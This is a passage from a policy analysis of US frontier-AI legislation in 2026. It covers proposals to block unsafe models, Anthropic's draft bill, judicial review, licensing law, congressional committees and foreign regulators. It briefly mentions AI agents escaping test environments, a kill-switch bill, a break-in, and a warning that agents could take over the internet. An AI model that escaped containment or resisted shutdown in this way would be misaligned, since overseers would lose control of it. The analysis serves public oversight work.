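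Three other senators were negotiating a bill that would give the government a real power to block certain unsafe models. They were the Republican majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of their plan. Developers of the most capable models would have a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a block in federal court.

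The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", according to its report, reprinted in Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A flexible standard can keep up with the technology. But if nobody defines it in advance, companies will be the first to judge what is reasonable, and they may not learn that an official disagrees until a model is nearly ready for release.

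Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter asking Senate leaders for firmer government oversight, with binding safety standards and required independent audits. The signatories, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, also wanted states to keep the right to set stricter rules, whereas the negotiators' draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

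By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had already said existing powers were enough, so he might have vetoed the bill anyway. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, four votes short of overcoming a filibuster.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, from July, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The June executive order allows for access up to 30 days before release but lets the developer decide whether to give it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that Warner's bill wouldn't require government approval for a release or make a company fix what the NSA found. If the NSA found a serious danger, officials would therefore have to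 persuade the developer to act or use another law, such as export controls.

Warner introduced his later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). The House was no closer to acting. Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with the AI executives at the White House that day and promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

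Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework on 7 October under which NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, would write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or agents that escape from test environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. MeriTalk reports that independent auditors would also check that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a covered model.

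NIST is a good choice to write technical standards, but it isn't a regulator and has little experience enforcing them. Congress would need to assign enforcement to another body or change NIST a great deal. Congress would also need to decide what happens after a failed audit. If a developer could not release a model without passing, a private auditor would in effect decide whether the model reached the market, and the developer would need a way to appeal.

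The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models that are already running. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House in July. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. Homeland Security could order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. A shutdown could work well for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for downloaded copies of an open model.

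Politico made Anthropic's draft public on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if a judge agreed that the risk was imminent and large enough. Developers would also have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

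### A disputed model under two procedures

An invented example shows how much it matters whether a judge acts before or after a model is blocked. A developer plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027. Government testers find that people with basic laboratory training can use it to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus in three attempts out of ten. The developer's study finds that the model gives no such help, and the developer says its filters stop nearly all requests of this kind. The testers estimate a 2% chance that the release will lead to a deadly attack within a year, while the developer estimates 0.1%.

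A regulator's order, roughly as in the Senate negotiators' draft, could work like this:

1. An official blocks the model on Friday 26 February, and the developer has to cancel the release.
2. The developer sues and asks a judge to suspend the order. It has to show, among other things, that it will probably win the case.
3. If the usual rules for reviewing agency decisions apply, the judge asks whether the official had a reasonable basis for the order. The official doesn't have to prove that the testers were right and the developer was wrong.
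4. The full case takes several months. Unless the judge suspends the order, the model stays off the market.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade the judge first:

1. Officials file their evidence on Friday. The developer can still release the model on Monday unless the judge acts.
2. The officials ask for a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can grant within hours. It normally lasts up to 14 days.
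3. At a fuller hearing, the officials must show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The judge compares the two studies.
4. If the judge isn't persuaded, the developer releases the model. The officials can appeal, but by then the model may have millions of users.

With evidence this evenly balanced, the regulator's order would probably stand and the request under Anthropic's draft would probably fail. A mistaken block would harm the developer and its customers, while a mistaken release would harm the public.

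Neither mistake is obviously worse. Suppose a month's delay costs the developer and its customers $300 million, while an attack would cause $50 billion in harm. If a month is enough to settle the dispute and prevent the attack, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 0.6%. The testers' estimate is well above that figure and the developer's is well below it, so the right decision depends on the probability they dispute.

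The word "imminent" would also be a problem. The officials would have to prove only a risk of an attack, not that one is likely, but a judge could still decide that a 2% chance over a year isn't imminent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. A judge might not consider even that danger imminent until most of the time to prepare had passed.

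American law already uses both procedures. The health secretary can immediately suspend the approval of a drug that poses an imminent hazard, and the manufacturer gets a hearing afterwards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has to ask a federal court to order the seizure of an imminently hazardous product. One reason for the difference may be that drugs need approval, while most consumer products don't.

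Congress could combine the two procedures by letting an official block a model for 14 days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. The developer would absorb any losses from a short delay, but the government would have to prove its case to extend the block. This seems better than either procedure alone, provided that officials couldn't issue a new 14-day order when the first expired.

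### Criticism of Anthropic's draft

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had criticised the June draft's limits on state law, said Anthropic's proposal was "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done. But he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Other safety advocates agreed with that comparison, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

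The FRONTIER Act requires essentially the same amount of harm as Anthropic's draft, but it lets the commerce secretary act on the secretary's own finding, whereas Anthropic's draft requires a judge. The FRONTIER Act also requires its verifiers to have a government licence. Anthropic's draft has no such requirement for evaluators, so officials would find it harder to get rid of a lenient one.

Critics also objected that the draft would override some state laws, such as those in California. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". The company could reply that its draft is such a law, but the critics dispute that.

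Anthropic conceded part of this criticism, saying that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the passage, The Next Web reports. A spokesperson said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that the government could rarely meet the standard in time.

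Anthropic has a good argument for involving a judge, since the government forced it to restrict Fable 5 in June without publishing its evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in making its products hard to block. The critics have a stronger case against requiring imminent harm than against requiring a judge's approval. Judges can act quickly in an emergency, but that doesn't help if the law makes officials wait until the danger is very close.

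### A new agency or an existing department

Some politicians still want a separate agency. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, also wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

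The pause would give AI companies a strong reason to support a new agency, because they couldn't continue advanced development until it existed. But opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to create the agency. The definition of superintelligence could cause further disputes. A summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) defines it to include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current models already do so at many tasks, so the definition's scope depends on how many tasks a system must do this well to qualify.

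An existing department would start with much more expertise than a new agency. Commerce has CAISI's testers, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have nuclear weapons experts and experience with classified work. Cantwell wants the laboratories and government specialists in cyber and biological defence to lead testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. A new agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts. Congress could let the new agency pay higher salaries, but it could do the same for CAISI.

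An existing department could also start sooner than a new agency. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up its programme. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, took a year to open, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until two years after that. A similar delay would be a serious problem for AI, since developers could release several generations of models before a new AI agency was fully working. Congress could reduce the problem by giving a department temporary powers while the new agency hired its staff.

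The risk of regulatory capture is harder to compare between a new AI agency and an existing department. A new agency would deal with only a few large developers, and many of its staff might hope to work for them later. A department has other responsibilities and is less dependent on one industry. But the Commerce Department's duty to promote American business could make it reluctant to block a valuable product. The Energy Department may therefore be the better place for testing, even if another department makes the final decision.

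The best argument for a separate agency is that it would be independent of the president. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight of models was unpredictable and its standards unclear, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that CAISI's staff report informally to the White House, which shows how easily a president's aides can get involved in a department's technical work. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that penalties must not depend on "political whims".

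A new AI agency might have little more freedom from the president than an office in the Commerce Department, even if Congress designated it as independent. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the consumer bureau's single director from dismissal by the president. Members of commissions traditionally had more protection, but in March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although the law allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

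Requiring a judge's approval to block a model would more reliably protect a company that the president dislikes, because federal judges have life tenure. It would not prevent favouritism towards a company that the president likes, because a judge can't make officials request a block. Congress could address this by requiring the testers to send serious findings directly to its committees, so that officials would at least have to explain why they did nothing.

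### Legal limits on licensing

Any agency that licensed frontier models would need a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. The government would therefore have trouble basing a general licensing system on an old law about exports or consumer protection.

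A statute might still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that blocks speech or publication in advance. Whether the rules on prior restraint apply to an AI model depends partly on whether the model, or what it writes, counts as speech.

Courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A trial court and then an appeals panel ruled that source code, which programmers can read, was protected speech. But the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion, and the case set no binding precedent.

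In *Governing AI R&D*, the most detailed treatment of these limits, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people use it to create, but not the model's weights. They still think a licensing system could survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts allow some administrative restraints that have enough safeguards. They are more doubtful about a law that made AI research secret, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to defend it.

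The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), when it struck down a state film licensing law. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court to keep a film off the screen. The censor has to prove the case, and the court has to rule promptly. The Court has since relaxed these rules for permits that don't depend on what someone says. If the *Freedman* rules applied to AI models, an official could block a model briefly but would need a judge to continue the block. An agency that could delay a model indefinitely would be much more likely to lose in court.

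Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be the larger obstacle. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite and consider comments, and explain its final decision. This often takes more than a year, and companies can then challenge the result in court. A rule based on the abilities of one generation of models could be out of date before it took effect. Agencies can skip the comment period when they have good cause, but courts interpret that exception narrowly.

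Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make replacing the computing threshold even slower. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it and the resolution became law. This would stop an official from extending the programme to thousands of ordinary models. It would also leave the old threshold in place if a developer found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power and Congress did not respond.

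Agencies have also lost some of their influence over what a law means. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overturned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now have to decide for themselves what the statute means. For example, officials with the legal power to block a model that poses an "imminent" risk might interpret this to include an attack that could happen within six months. A judge could respect their technical knowledge but still decide that "imminent" means days.

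Judges still usually give more weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as how often a model helped testers make a virus, than to its interpretations of the law. If Congress wrote into the statute that a danger within six months is enough, the agency would only have to establish the facts. Congress can also expressly give an agency some discretion to define a term, although the courts will check whether the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion.

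The Constitution's guarantee of due process raises a smaller difficulty. A company that already has a licence may have a legal right to keep it, and the government would then normally have to give notice and hold a hearing before revoking it. Mark and Scher recommend that the law say exactly when that right begins. Courts have long allowed officials to act first and hold the hearing afterwards in emergencies, such as when spoiled food must be seized. A short block on a dangerous model would probably be lawful on the same grounds if the developer could quickly challenge the evidence.

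## The dispute over a new AI committee in Congress

A bill on frontier AI normally has to go through congressional committees, and no committee is responsible for AI as a whole. Congress therefore has its own dispute over who should lead. Some senators want a new AI committee, while some of the lawmakers who will run existing committees in 2027 want those committees to keep their share of responsibility for AI.

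### What the 2026 election changed

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026. By late November they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three races undecided, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

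AI was an issue in the campaign. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But the poll combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models.

Democrats can't enact a law without Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes 290 House members and 67 senators if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Investigations don't need the president's signature, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026) predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come before any new law.

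Committee chairs will have most of this power. They decide which hearings to hold and which bills get a vote. The chairs of the House Oversight and Judiciary committees also need only consult the senior member of the other party before issuing a subpoena, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The House could change this when it adopts new rules in January, but Democrats have little reason to weaken their own chairs. Senate chairs usually need the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena.

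Subpoenas could get Congress information that AI companies would not volunteer. When members of Congress asked about the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, OpenAI could largely choose what to tell them. House Democratic committee leaders have since asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, National Law Review reports, but the request isn't binding. From January, a committee chair could subpoena the records of a particular incident. The chair would still have to know roughly what to ask for, so subpoenas can't replace a law that requires companies to report incidents.

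A company that ignores a subpoena risks a contempt charge. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a company on good terms with the administration might take that risk. However, the Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply.

Trump's officials will probably be harder to question. According to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), White House counsel William Scharf has already warned Robert Garcia, the California Democrat likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality". Congress may therefore learn more from OpenAI about the break-in than from the Commerce Department about its export-control order against Anthropic.

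### How the committees divide AI

Each committee's share of AI policy depends on the agencies and laws it already oversees. The table lists the main committees and the Democrats likely to lead them. House chairs don't become official until their party and then the full House approve them.

| Committee | Main share of AI policy | Likely Democratic leader |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Consumer protection, and the standards agency NIST | Maria Cantwell |
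| House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection and communications | Frank Pallone, now its top Democrat |
| House Science | Federal research and NIST, including the testing office CAISI | Zoe Lofgren |
| Judiciary, in both chambers | Criminal law, courts, antitrust and copyright | Jamie Raskin (House), Sheldon Whitehouse (Senate) |
| Armed Services, in both chambers | The Pentagon's purchase and use of AI | Adam Smith (House) |
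| Intelligence, in both chambers | The NSA and other spy agencies | Jim Himes (House), now its top Democrat |

Other committees also oversee parts of AI policy. Export controls belong to Foreign Affairs in the House but to Banking in the Senate. The June order on testing models assigned work to the NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which answer to different committees. Each committee can question its own agency, but none is clearly responsible for assessing whether the whole arrangement works.

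The division also slows bills. The House speaker can send a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over it, while the Senate normally sends it to only one. Saxena reports that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan split their AI package to avoid this problem, but the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and were still awaiting a hearing in mid-September.

Jurisdiction can matter more than expertise. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and chairs the House's AI task force, but Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to the Miami Herald.

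A dispute over Nvidia shows how investigations suffer when committees work separately. In early December, House investigators interviewed Jensen Huang, the chipmaker's chief executive, about how its chips had got around export controls. The Intelligence Committee was absent. Himes complained that its members were "uniquely positioned" to ask those questions because they receive regular secret briefings, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee then questioned Huang separately.

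Dividing the work among several committees has some advantages. The Armed Services committees understand military contracts, and the Judiciary committees understand criminal law. If one chair has no interest in AI safety, another committee might still hold a public hearing on it.

### Which committees can write bills

The proposals use three terms that are easy to confuse:

- A standing committee is permanent and covers a defined set of subjects. It can amend a bill and send it to the full chamber for a vote, which Congress calls "reporting" the bill.
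- A select committee has a particular purpose and is usually temporary. Most can investigate and make recommendations but can't report bills.
- A joint committee has members from both chambers. None of today's permanent joint committees can report bills.

A select committee has whatever powers its founding resolution gives it, so some can handle legislation. The House and Senate intelligence committees are formally "select" but are permanent and can report bills. In 2002 a temporary House committee assembled the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, using recommendations from the standing committees. The House passed the bill about five weeks after setting up the committee.

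Congress doesn't need a new panel just to hold hearings on AI. Two existing committees have already held them, though neither can report a bill. The House's select committee on China held one in June 2025 (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). A year earlier, the Joint Economic Committee heard four experts discuss AI and economic growth (Miller, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, 2024).

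House Democrats could create a select committee in January by including it in the rules they adopt with a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents could filibuster a resolution to create one. A joint committee would be the hardest to set up because both chambers would have to agree.

### Who wants a new committee

Before the election, two Democratic senators proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, Ruben Gallego of Arizona on 9 September and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico on 24 September. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", and that working groups can teach lawmakers about AI but can't provide sustained oversight. He wanted the committee to coordinate the existing ones rather than replace them, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). His letter didn't specify the committee's members or exact jurisdiction.

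John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, revived the idea during the contest for Senate majority leader between Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. In a letter of 19 November, he told both candidates that the Senate should consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted the next leader to have a plan for outside evaluation of models and for cyber and biological risks. He withheld his endorsement, which gave the candidates a reason to respond.

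Van Hollen supported the idea, saying "we need a joint committee" because AI affects so many parts of life, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. It's unclear whether by "joint" he meant that the committee should include House members. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants both chambers involved. It argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the danger of AI automating its own research is too urgent for Congress to delay.

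Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, told reporters that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Commerce already has staff who know NIST and the main bills, while a new committee would need time to hire its own. But Hickenlooper and Luján both said a new committee would complement the existing ones, so Cruz's objection applies mainly to a stronger proposal than theirs.

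Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who will lead the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics", including which topics the committee would cover. This is probably the most useful response, because the effect of the committee would depend on its powers. If it could only hold hearings, it wouldn't take jurisdiction from other committees but might achieve little. If it controlled all AI bills, it would take work from nearly every other chair. Bernie Sanders, who will probably chair the Senate's health and labour committee, didn't endorse the proposal either.

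Schumer defeated Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 for the leadership of the Senate Democrats on 1 December, with six Democrats backing someone else or not voting, according to Scripps News' *Senate Democrats stick with Schumer despite leadership challenge*. Schumer hasn't taken a position on a new committee. His spokeswoman said before the vote that he was preparing an "ambitious AI agenda" with the incoming heads of committees, which suggests he may rely on them. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a Senate committee.

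In the House, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the Democrat likely to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one the next month to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Though self-interested, they can reasonably argue that another committee would add a step when Congress is already slow.

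In December 2025, Jeffries set up an alternative to a select committee, a House Democratic commission on AI, and made Pallone and Lofgren two of its five leaders, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025). Both would lead committees that could lose work to a select committee. When an interviewer asked Jeffries about AI risk in September, he pointed to the commission.

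The commission has its own critics. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* cites a review of campaign records by The Lever, which found that the commission's members had received outsized support from AI-linked donors. The donations don't prove that the members will oppose strong rules, and one of the five, Ted Lieu, co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. A select committee could face the same criticism, because Jeffries would have a large say in choosing its Democrats.

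Earlier efforts support Luján's complaint about temporary groups. Schumer's working group produced a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI over three years. The House's 24-member task force, announced the same year, was expected to write a report but not legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. Neither led Congress to pass a general law on frontier AI. A select committee with subpoena power would be stronger than these groups, but it would still depend on other committees to advance its bills.

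### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

House members have already formed a caucus, which is a weaker kind of group than a committee. On 19 November, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its 29 initial members, 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, included Lofgren, Himes, Lieu, Trahan and Obernolte.

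A caucus is a voluntary association of lawmakers. This one plans to draft and endorse bills, brief members quickly after serious incidents, help congressional offices find experts, raise public awareness and influence Congress's AI agenda. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) also describes the caucus as a way for members outside the main committees to take part.

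The caucus can't issue subpoenas or report bills. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's systems, the caucus could invite the developer to explain what happened, but the developer could decline. Its influence will come mostly from members who also sit on the relevant committees. They could use the caucus to agree on a bill before the committees start competing over it, and the eight Republicans could help find votes in their party.

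### The atomic energy precedent

Congress once gave a single committee control over bills on a new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine House members. Bills mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, which could report them to both chambers. The law also required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the nuclear programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

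The committee's members and staff gained knowledge that few others in Congress had, partly because they could see secret information. That knowledge sometimes helped them challenge the commission. In 1956 the committee learned that the commission's safety advisers doubted there was enough evidence that a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, alerted Michigan's governor, but the commission approved construction anyway. In 1957 Congress passed a law that the committee had written to make such safety reviews public.

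But the committee also wanted nuclear power to grow, and sometimes pushed the commission to build reactors faster. The same 1957 law limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, of which the government would cover $500 million. That encouraged companies to build reactors, but it also weakened their financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in *Government of the Atom* (1963) that the committee had come to make nuclear policy as well as oversee it. Its members therefore had a stake in the programme they were supposed to watch.

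Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977, a few years after it abolished the commission. In January of that year, the House had already taken away the committee's control over bills in that chamber and divided the work among standing committees.

Because private companies build frontier models and several agencies share the oversight, an AI committee would be less likely to grow attached to a single agency, but it could grow too close to the companies. If one committee controlled every AI bill, the industry would have fewer lawmakers to persuade, and it already spends money on congressional races. Truthout reports that Leading the Future, an AI industry political group with $100 million, spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, when he ran for Congress in 2026.

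The precedent is a good reason to give a new committee expert staff, subpoena power and a right to timely information from the agencies. It is also a reason not to give it exclusive control over bills. A temporary select committee could investigate and draft proposals, while the standing committees kept their power to amend and report them. The House speaker could send each proposal to the standing committees with a deadline, so that the select committee's work does not become another unused report.

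## How other governments have assigned the job

The European Union already has an office that can investigate frontier developers and a law under which they can face large fines, while Congress debates which committee should handle AI. China requires companies to register many AI services before the public can use them. Britain has a much larger team of government testers than the United States, but no law that requires developers to cooperate with them. Canada has an AI minister with little power over developers.

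| | European Union | United Kingdom | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | AI Office, inside the European Commission | AI minister and a committee under the prime minister | Several ministries; the Cyberspace Administration handles public services | AI minister |
| Legal basis | AI Act | No frontier AI law | Cybersecurity and data laws, and rules based on them | No frontier AI law |
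| Power to compel developers | Information, access, corrections and fines | None | Registration, inspection and suspension | None specific to frontier AI |
| Technical staff | About 36 in the unit that evaluates models | Over 100 | No clear public figure | A small safety institute |
| What it takes to undo | A new EU law | A decision by the prime minister | A decision by the party leadership | A decision by the prime minister |

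### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, if a company offers them in the EU, wherever that company is based. Developers must document these models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

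These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. It used that year to hold technical meetings with developers about how they handled systemic risks. Most leading Western developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, although Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to respond to a suspected problem in stages. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matches each power to an article of the act:

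1. The office requests documents and other information from the developer (Article 91).
2. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it (Article 92). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this can include independent evaluators and access to source code.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93).
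4. The Commission can fine the developer (Article 101).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €40 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

This is a power to block rather than a licence. The intermediate steps are smaller remedies of a kind the US government lacked when it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

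The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

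The office is short of staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a Commission official who put the whole office at about 145 people, and the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, who estimated that supervising the most powerful models would by itself probably take more than 150. The article attributes the slow hiring largely to rigid EU pay scales.

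Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a new panel of 60 independent scientists will help. The panel can advise and raise alarms, but it can't replace full-time staff who know a particular developer's systems. The office could probably handle one serious investigation well, but several at once would be difficult.

Legal powers also don't guarantee that officials hear about a problem in time. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The break-in happened a few weeks before the office could penalise anyone, so it is weak evidence of how well enforcement works now.

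An amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, but only eight of the 27 member states had named their main contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to Gao.

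The arrangement is fairly durable, because the Commission must propose any change to the act and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to it. But the Omnibus shows that they can agree to weaken the timetable when industry complains. Pressure from Washington may threaten enforcement more than repeal does. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat action under the law as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission could respond to that pressure by opening fewer cases.

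### Britain's AI minister and AI Security Institute

In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department that had housed the AI Security Institute (AISI) and moved the institute into the office that serves the prime minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet. On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Narayan therefore sets policy from day to day, but Burnham can settle disputes between departments.

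AISI is the British counterpart of CAISI and has over 100 technical staff, including former senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The government pledged it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Pinsent Masons. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports that the government added £120 million in October.

Money and expertise have helped AISI get access to models. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to test both Mythos and Fable before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Developers have reasons to cooperate, because a skilled outside team may find flaws they missed.

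But the institute has no right to see a model, and had trouble getting access that September. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites Politico reporting that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, after several weeks of talks with American officials and the companies, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

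A British law would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would help with a reluctant company. But if the US government forbade the company to share the model, the company might have to stay out of the British market. The EU could face the same conflict, but companies would have more reason to find a solution because its market is much larger.

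No frontier AI bill had appeared in the UK by the start of December. Jones (2026) reports in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that the King's Speech in May, which lists the government's planned laws, did not include one. Burnham's government has instead promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), officials said they would also look at how AI incidents and near misses should be reported, but they did not commit to making developers report them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

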